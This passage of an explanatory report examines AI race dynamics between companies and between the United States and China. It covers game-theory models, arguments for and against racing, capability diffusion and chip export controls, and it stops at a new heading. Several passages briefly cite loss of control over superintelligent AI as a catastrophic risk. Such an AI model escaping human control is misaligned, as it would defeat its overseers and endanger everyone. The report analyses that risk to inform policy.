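The prize helps explain why a maximum risk of 90% didn't deter more people. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice carries a 10% risk of a setback but turns a tie into a win. This raises the player's expected share of the prize from 50 units to about 90.

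The strongest pattern was that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just made one, allowing for the player's own last choice and position in the race. But in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which also allowed for differences between pairs of players, the link was less than half as strong as in their main analysis and just short of statistical significance.

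The effect in the paper's title is weaker. In one version of the analysis, when both players had been safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%, which was barely significant (p = 0.048). A similar version that left out the player's first choice gave 27%, which was not significant (p = 0.113). After players had themselves been unsafe, the relationship disappeared or reversed. The researchers looked for this effect only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

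The experiment is only indirect evidence about AI laboratories. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, without customers, regulators or colleagues to answer to. Their unsafe choices risked only their own winnings, while a laboratory's could harm outsiders. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much safer people would have been without one. The experiment does suggest that threatening careless winners with larger losses may have little effect when winning is worth much more than a tie.

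### How AI companies have behaved

The heads of leading AI companies describe a situation much like the one in these models. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, when asked in January 2026, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Such statements commit them to little as long as no agreement is in sight. Critics also suspect that government limits would mainly protect the established companies' profits.

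Anthropic's conduct is a more demanding test because the company had made a promise that could put it at a disadvantage. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would be less able to do useful safety research.

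In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cite the February decision. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

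The models partly support Anthropic's argument. In Gan's main scenario, if one of three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of compute they devote to research only from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

It also matters which company stops. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team and 0.4 ahead of the third. If the second team withdraws, the leader can double its safety precautions, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. If the leader withdraws, the second team wins with a lead of 0.2 over the third, and the chance of disaster stays at 80%.

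Anthropic would have to reply that it is more careful than its rivals, so its staying in the race makes a safe outcome more likely. Neither model includes such a difference. The claim may be true, but every company has a reason to believe it about itself, and outsiders can't easily check it. Whichever company is most careful, dropping the promise also makes rivals slower to trust the next pledge, because they have seen a company withdraw one on the grounds that others had not made it.

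The February decision is clear evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, because Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason. The decision does not show how much safety work Anthropic does. Other lapses are harder to attribute to competition. OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, possibly because it was rushing, but companies without close rivals miss warnings too.

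### What pushes companies towards safety

Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to be careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describes several. Customers who can tell that a product is unsafe will refuse to buy it or will pay less. Accidents damage a company's reputation, courts can make it compensate the victims, and repeated failures may lead governments to impose burdensome rules. Employees and managers may also care about the effects of their work, regardless of profit.

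Askell and colleagues doubt that these pressures are strong enough for AI. The pressures would produce the right amount of safety if markets worked perfectly and customers and companies knew exactly how much harm a product could do. But customers can't inspect a complex model for dangers any more than airline passengers can inspect a plane's software. If they wait to see what goes wrong, the harm may be serious by the time they find out.

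Many victims of unsafe AI may not be its customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 because of a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. A bank will notice if its AI system makes mistakes with accounts, and may change supplier, but it has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon.

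Liability should make developers pay for harm to outsiders, but a company can't pay more than it owns. In the earlier example of a release worth 10 with a 1% chance of disaster, a developer worth only 500 would expect to pay at most 5 in compensation, so it would still go ahead. The largest disasters might also destroy the courts that would hear the case. Liability and reputation therefore work better against frequent, moderate, easily traced harms than against rare catastrophes.

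The pressure to hurry may also be weaker than race models assume. Askell and colleagues point out that companies entering a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and avoid the leader's mistakes. In many industries these advantages outweigh those of being first. AI development may also have no finish line, in which case a company that loses a few months can still recover. In the race model, both points correspond to lower enmity, so a leader can take more safety precautions with the same lead.

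Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it easier for companies to be careful together: they trust each other, they all gain a lot from cooperating, they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates, a company that is careful alone doesn't lose much, and one that cheats doesn't gain much. The danger of a catastrophe means that all of them could lose a lot, but it doesn't protect the company that slows down first. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies could start by collaborating on safety research and opening more of their development to outside oversight. Both would let companies build trust before any of them had to give up a lead.

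## Whether racing serves a country's own interest

A government can order its own companies to slow down, but no one has that authority over the United States or China. Either country would slow down only if its leaders thought this served its own interest, and their judgment would depend partly on what they expected the other to do. The rivalry could resemble any of three simple games.

### Three games

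Suppose two countries can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, nothing changes and each scores 0. A country that wins safely scores 10, and the loser scores −10. If the winner loses control of its AI, both score −90. When both race, each is equally likely to win. This setup, including the example of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, follows *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post.

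If the risk of losing control is 2%, a country that races alone has an expected score of 8, which is 98% of 10 minus 2% of 90. Each table below shows one country's expected score, and the same table applies to its rival.

| Prisoner's dilemma | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −11.6 |
| Race | 8 | −1.8 |

Racing scores higher in both columns, so each country should race whatever it expects the other to do. Both then score −1.8, although both would have scored 0 by holding back. A country that fully trusts its rival to hold back still gains 8 by racing, so trust doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma. Diplomats would have to impose a penalty of more than 8 for cheating, for example through sanctions.

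The table changes if the risk rises to 20%.

| Assurance game | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −26 |
| Race | −10 | −18 |

A country now does better by racing only if its rival races. This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt. An agreement to hold back can last because neither country gains by breaking it. But a race can last too, because a country that stopped alone would see its payoff fall from −18 to −26. The diplomats' main task is to make each country confident enough that the other is holding back.

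The game changes when the risk of catastrophe reaches 10%, because racing against a restrained rival is then worth 90% of 10 minus 10% of 90, which is zero. This threshold would be 1% if a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it were only as bad as winning is good.

The harm from losing the race doesn't change this turning point, but it does change how confident a country needs to be that its rival will hold back. At a risk of 20%, and with the harm from losing set at 10, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If the harm were 30, the country would need to be at least 62% confident.

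So far we have assumed that two racers are no more dangerous than one. But two rivals might cut corners to beat each other, or go to war. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% with one racer and 20% with two.

| Chicken | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −11.6 |
| Race | 8 | −18 |

This is a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each country wants to race if the other won't, but would rather let the other win than have both race. Each therefore has a reason to look as if it will never back down, and both suffer if neither does. Diplomats would need to keep leaders from committing to the race so publicly that they can't back down, and perhaps offer the country that gives way a share of the benefits. If both countries promised to hold back, there would still need to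 be penalties for breaking the promise, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The outcome of each game depends on what leaders believe about the risk. If one country puts it at 2% and the other at 20%, the first will race regardless. The second would prefer that both hold back, but it will race too if it understands its rival's view. A shared assessment of the risk could therefore be as useful as a promise to hold back.

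Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a similar turning point in a different model. Two countries race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace people at most or all mental tasks, and one of them is certain to succeed. Each chooses between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Suppose that if only one country speeds up, its chance of being first rises from 50% to 80%, and that being first is worth 10 more than being second. Speeding up is then worth 3 (30% of 10), so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the expected harm to each country from the extra risk exceeds 3.

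Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, each country can then keep the other at the normal pace by threatening to race in every later round if the other races. This works if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and if both countries get better returns in the meantime from the normal pace than from racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise suggests that risks that accumulate along the way could create conditions for cooperation.

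### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in a series of essays in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes his warning that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He fears that an authoritarian government with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. A country that expected this would find second place intolerable, even if it also feared losing control of AI.

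Aschenbrenner also argues that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to work on safety during the most dangerous phase, and then let it negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, because in it a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions without being overtaken.

His third argument is that a rival may not show restraint in return. He thinks any agreement would be very unstable around the time of superintelligence, because either side could break out of it and win before the other caught up. He points to the poor record of treaties on climate change, which he considers a much easier problem.

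Hunter Ash, another supporter of racing quoted in the post, compares AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb and keep it to deter an attack without using it. But if superintelligence takes effect as soon as someone builds it, a country that held back would have no way to retaliate. Ash concludes that racing makes sense unless the risk of catastrophe is well above 50%.

Some supporters add that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, and may need AI's help to make later systems safe. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

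US officials have used similar language. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race. On 13 September 2026 President Trump played down the need for the government to check AI development, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He acknowledged that some regulation was necessary, but worried about giving up the US lead over China and said that winning would help address the risks.

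The fear of permanent defeat assumes that a lead would be decisive and lasting. The argument about caution assumes that the leader would use its lead to work on safety, which a government worried about falling behind might never feel able to do. The argument about unreturned restraint assumes that either the rival wants to race whatever happens or nobody could detect a breakout in time.

The comparison with climate treaties is weak if the game is an assurance game. A country gains by burning coal while others cut back, but it makes itself worse off by racing alone at a 20% risk. Ash's figure of 50% is correct only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, and most people would consider extinction much worse than that. But a commenter on the forum post notes that individual leaders might expect superintelligence to cure ageing and save their own lives. A leader who valued winning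 that highly could accept a very large risk.

### The case against

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from the racers' own assumptions. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They then describe three dangers a country would have to overcome to win.

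The first is war, because a rival might attack the project before it was finished. The rival would have no reason to attack if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. But a rival that didn't understand the stakes would have no reason to race either, a very large project would be hard to hide, and a rival that could win would make the country's own victory uncertain.

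The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power would also threaten the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that AI would probably bring a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely quickly, which is also when it would be hardest to control.

Finally, the few people in charge of such a system could seize power at home. An American victory might therefore destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect, particularly if the government had rushed the project and kept it secret.

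Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries are in an assurance game. In their illustration, a country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it is left behind. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even fairly unreliable verification could be enough to justify restraint.

The threshold is low because they value shared restraint so highly. They also describe a case in which a country would go ahead. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. A government concerned only with national survival would then build. Inspections that reduced the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision.

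Their argument therefore depends on both governments recognising the dangers and each knowing that the other does. A government that believed in the military advantage but dismissed the risk of losing control might still race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs one step at a time:

| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
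|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma, even though a race has become more harmful. The game changes only once racing alone is worth no more than shared restraint, as in the third row, or less, as in the last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that the exact numbers are arbitrary, but the argument depends on how the payoffs rank.

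They give several reasons to doubt that the winner could dominate. The leader might need to be many stages ahead, and the rival could keep the gap small by stealing the leader's model or learning from its outputs. They rate AI companies' security in 2025 at levels two to three on a five-level scale, where the highest level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reply to the argument that safety research needs powerful AI. Much of that research is testing for danger, and such tests are of little use to a country that can't stop when a system fails them. If a race makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. New laws and treaties also take time to make, however capable the AI is.

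They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think this certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country's own choice affects its rival's. A country that starts racing because it fears another could lead that country to race too.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad a loss of control would have to be before a selfish country held back. In the model, a country that races develops AI faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A country that pauses develops AI more slowly and without that risk. The paper's formulas give the thresholds below for two evenly matched countries. Each threshold is the harm from losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

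| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| A safe loser still gets 30% of the winner's benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, but the outcome is twice as uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, a country that considers a loss of control five times as bad as winning is good should pause only if it trusts its rival to pause. If it considers a loss of control ten times as bad, it should pause whatever its rival does. Sharing the benefits lowers both thresholds. Greater uncertainty about the outcome also lowers them, because racing then does less to improve a country's chances.

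When one country is well ahead and pauses, the other may race anyway, as supporters of racing fear. Suppose the leader's lead is a third larger than the speed a country gains by racing. If a loss of control is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader should pause even though the follower will race to overtake it. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but the leader accepts this because it is more afraid of losing control.

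This result supports caution more clearly than it supports a ban. In the model, a country that "pauses" can still build superintelligence and win, but it does so more slowly and with no risk. No real developer can promise zero risk. A country that halted completely could not win the prize while the halt lasted, so a halt would be harder to justify on selfish grounds.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. They cite warnings from scientists, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments then set up. But the model depends on what national leaders believe, and Trump's remarks in September suggest that public concern has had only a limited effect on him.

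Rendall and colleagues challenge Aschenbrenner's plan, arguing that at most one country can win the race and that it might not be the United States. The plan assumes that China would not attack before the Americans succeeded. The United States would then have to pressure Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. The plan also requires a US government that cares about safety, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

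A race could make war more likely before anyone had won. Governments can't count AI the way they count missiles, and they often misjudge what it can do, so two countries could both expect to win a war. A country that feared falling behind might also let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, which would leave people less time to correct a mistake.

Sarah Kreps argues instead, in the Perry World House volume, that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable. If the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, a slowdown could prolong the danger. This is a good reason to consider what happens during a pause, but it supports racing only if the balance of power would be clearer and safer after AGI. The balance might be neither clearer nor safer if AI kept improving rapidly after that point.

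### How two cautious countries could end up racing

The security dilemma explains how two countries that both prefer restraint could still race. When one country arms to protect itself, its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are only for defence, so it arms too. The first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both have spent more and become less safe, even though neither wanted to attack.

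Abraham and colleagues point out that the problem is worse when the same equipment can be used for attack or defence. Much AI can be used for both. A system that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own networks or break into another's, and a new data centre could serve hospitals or weapons designers. Restrictions on a rival cause similar suspicion, because a government that limits exports for its own safety also holds the other country back.

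In a September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on chip sales. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. Amodei may have meant the chip restrictions to make a slowdown safe for the United States, but Chinese officials could reasonably see them as a way to make American superiority permanent.

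A country can reduce such suspicion by doing something that a country bent on winning would avoid. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing AI safety research in the same spirit, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. This works best for methods that make AI safer without making it much more capable, because sharing other methods would also help the rival catch up.

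### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Public evidence that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence is weak. In 2025 the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found no support for the idea in official rhetoric, investment or the concentration of resources. He concluded that people and organisations associated with the United States had created and promoted almost all of the story. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in policies that favour competition. That interest is a reason to check the companies' claims, but it doesn't make them false.

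Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to behaviour that would be strange in an all-out race. As of 2025, governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models' weights. ABC News also reports that US companies are pursuing frontier models while China seeks wide adoption of cheaper, open ones.

Publishing a model is better evidence than an official statement, because it gives rivals something useful. But a company that is behind may publish a model to win customers, and it could keep a better one to itself. US restrictions on chip sales also make Chinese behaviour harder to interpret, since China might hold back for lack of chips.

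Chinese officials say they want to cooperate. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to the United States, told a defence conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should build a dialogue on AI. Xi Jinping has also mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. These statements show that Chinese leaders know about the danger, but a government with a secret project could make them too.

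Others see signs of a race. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, points to a plan that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in 2025. Roussel and colleagues describe it as a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The plan doesn't prove that the Chinese government shares Wu's goal, but if Alibaba succeeded, Beijing might gain a superintelligence without having started a project of its own. The US government has also accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems. Such copying would help a country keep up, whether or not it was trying to reach superintelligence first.

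US aims are also less clear than Trump's language suggests. His administration has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports, and under certain conditions it allows Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to help its main rival in this way. In 2024 Katzke and Futerman distinguished a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of staying ahead in technology generally, and Trump's statements fit either aim. Since September 2026, US government documents have used "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the phrase alone is not evidence of a plan to build AI far beyond human ability.

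American companies are openly trying to build AGI with their government's encouragement, while there is little evidence that the Chinese state is trying to build it. But much of the research on China dates from 2025, and public sources would be unlikely to reveal a secret project. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that China is certain to race, but too weak for the United States to assume that China would hold back without an agreement.

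Some precautions make sense whether or not racing serves a country's interest. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. This would make second place less frightening and so reduce the pressure to race. But the security dilemma applies to these measures too, because a rival might mistake better defences for preparations to attack.

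## Why early agreement may be easier, and the case for waiting

Two governments that would both gain from an agreement still have to decide when to seek one. In 1980 David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University in Britain, described a dilemma in steering a new technology. While the technology is young, governments can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have built their lives around it, and change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming". In 1900, for example, few people foresaw the smog and traffic that cars would bring. By 1970 the problems were obvious, but millions of people could no longer get to work without a car.

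Supporters of an early agreement on AI mainly fear that governments will act too late to change anything, while people who would rather wait mainly fear that governments will act before they understand the problem.

### The reasons to act early

An agreement made now would need few parties. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have proposed an international ban on the largest training runs, and his analysis assumes such a ban. The United States and China lead both in AI and in world politics, so they could make the agreement between themselves and bring in their allies. This would be harder if more countries developed frontier AI, or if fewer countries sided clearly with one of the two.

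Nearly all high-end AI chips also come from a few factories, which depend on a few suppliers of memory and of the lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they left the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially if they were smuggled, although most of the world's AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres.

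Countries may also find it easier to agree on fair terms before they know who will win. Suppose the winner's prize is worth 100, and a race would cost each country 10 in expected damage. If each has a 50% chance of winning, each expects 40 from a race, so both would do better by sharing the prize equally. If one country's chance rises to 70%, it expects 60 and will refuse an equal share. The two could still agree on an unequal split, because the weaker country expects only 20 from a race. But uncertainty makes agreement easier only if both countries acknowledge it. If each believes that its own chance is 70%, each will demand at least 60, and no division of 100 can satisfy both.

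Opposition to restricting AI grows over time. As companies, armies and households come to depend on AI, it becomes easier to see what they would lose under restrictions, and investors lose more if progress stops. AI companies also have more money for lobbying. Barnett cites one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics. He suggests that governments could reduce opposition by letting people keep using existing systems and restricting only the development of more dangerous ones.

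Finally, institutions take years to build. Diplomats in Geneva began work on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980 and finished the text in 1992, and it took effect in 1997. AI develops much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and a company can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years. Engineers also need time to develop devices that could show how a chip is being used. The existing ones are mostly prototypes, and working versions would have to withstand attacks by states.

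Some of these changes are easier to undo than others. Barnett classifies them roughly as follows:

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | The spread of chips to unknown places; the spread of chip production; society's dependence on AI; a world with more independent powers |
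| Reversible | AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspection |

If Barnett is right, the spread of methods and models is a better reason to hurry than the growth of lobbying.

### How the number of capable actors grows

About a year after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in 2020, researchers at the Chinese company Huawei released one of comparable size. Roughly six months after that, about six developers had done so, including some in South Korea and Israel, according to the AI Safety Fundamentals team. Some researchers thought the Chinese models performed much worse, but the example shows how quickly others can follow once one developer has shown that something is possible.

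Followers also need less compute than pioneers, because better methods and data reduce the amount required for a given capability. Estimates of the rate vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its higher estimate on the model trained with the least compute at each level of capability, and gives some levels more weight than others.

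The table shows how the price of a system that costs $1 billion today would fall at three of these rates, if the whole cost fell at the same rate as the compute.

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $500 million | $250 million | $63 million |
| Threefold | $333 million | $111 million | $12 million |
| Tenfold | $100 million | $10 million | $100,000 |

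If the price fell fiftyfold a year, it would be $160 after four years, which is a good reason not to extend the highest estimates that far.

The total cost probably falls more slowly than the compute required. Much of the improvement may come from better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. Some improvements also help large projects more than small ones. Epoch AI describes one set of experiments in which a modern type of model needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type in a very small training run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. A group with little compute might therefore gain less than average.

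Even the threefold rate would greatly increase the number of capable actors. Suppose that ten organisations could spend $1 billion on a system, and that each tenfold drop in price let ten times as many afford it, which roughly matches how company sizes are distributed. After four years, 810 organisations could afford it. Many would lack the staff, the chips or the wish to build it, but the risk from many independent actors grows even if only some try.

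The cost of training frontier systems, by contrast, is rising. Epoch AI finds that it grows 3.5-fold a year, which would turn $1 billion into $150 billion after four years. The number of developers at the frontier could therefore shrink while the number able to match today's systems grows. The developers at the frontier matter most to a country that fears domination. A country that fears a biological attack also has to worry about older models, because a model capable of helping with an attack remains capable after the frontier has moved on.

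The delay before others catch up is short. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability, slightly more than in October 2025. Britain's government AI institute put the lag in hacking and related skills at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. These comparisons depend on benchmarks, which developers can train for, so the lag in practical use may be longer. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue.

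### Open weights, copying and theft

Publishing a model's weights spreads a capability much faster than falling training costs do. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but Barnett notes that one cluster of a few chips can run it. Running costs also fall quickly, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

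The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which a fast home internet connection can download in a few hours. Once thousands of people have a copy, a government can order the developer to delete its own but can't find the rest. If only a small group received the weights, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but could hardly prove that nobody had kept a copy. Even a developer that never releases a model would struggle to prove that it had deleted the model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and repeatedly saves the model.

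In return, openness lets users adapt a model to their own needs, study it and work on it together. They can also keep using it when a supplier refuses to help, as Hugging Face did when it defended itself with a Chinese model. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the United Nations Security Council in September that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Open models make domination by one actor less likely, but they also help malicious actors, so the best policy may be to publish most models and withhold those that could help someone kill on a large scale.

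A developer that keeps its weights secret can still lose much of its lead, because a rival can train its own model on the better model's answers, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with only 3% of the original training compute. DistilBERT was trained with full access to the original, but a competitor usually sees only the answers, so it would probably need more compute. Stolen weights need no further training, so a capability could reach another government before the public knew it existed.

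### Attempts to slow the spread

Chips are easier to control than ideas, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. American policy has changed direction several times. The Biden administration wrote a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and began reviewing them case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In November BIS tightened the rules again.

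The November rule concerns chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips. Before the new rule, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put the foreign computing power available to China through remote access in 2026 at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips, and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

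Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the main terms:

- Suppliers need a licence for any data centre in the world that serves companies based in China, Macau and certain other countries, if its computing power exceeds a set limit. The limit corresponds to roughly 750 H100 chips.
- Data centres that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain the licence.
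- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

Overseas data centres must also identify their end users, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

China has much less computing power of its own. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the data centre has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's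 Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of it is only about 12% of Colossus 2. Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*.

Although China is far behind in hardware, its models have stayed only about seven months behind American ones. Rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation probably explain part of this, and the United States is now trying to stop all three. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. If that is right, even a broad crackdown would gain the United States only months. Defenders could use that time to repair software, or two governments could use it to finish a negotiation, but the governments would still need something to negotiate.

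Controls may also speed up the development of substitutes. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the American controls of October 2023 as a bet that time favored the United States, even as China tried to replace American technology faster. So far the bet has held up fairly well. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch Nvidia, because export controls limit the most important ways it could expand. But even an inferior Chinese chip industry would complicate an agreement, because inspectors would have to watch a second supply chain.

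The remote-access rule could cause a similar problem. Barnett wants governments to favour renting chips over selling them to small buyers, because rented chips stay in large data centres that inspectors can find. If the rule leads Chinese developers to switch from rented chips in Malaysia to Huawei chips at home, the United States will know less about what they are doing.

Controls can also intensify the rivalry. In October 2025 China announced new restrictions on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic products. It then agreed to suspend them in exchange for a one-year suspension of an American export rule, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion*. The episode shows that controls can provoke retaliation, but also that governments can trade them for concessions. A control that the United States would lift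 in return for inspections might help an agreement, but one meant to keep China behind permanently gives Beijing little reason to sign.

### The case for waiting

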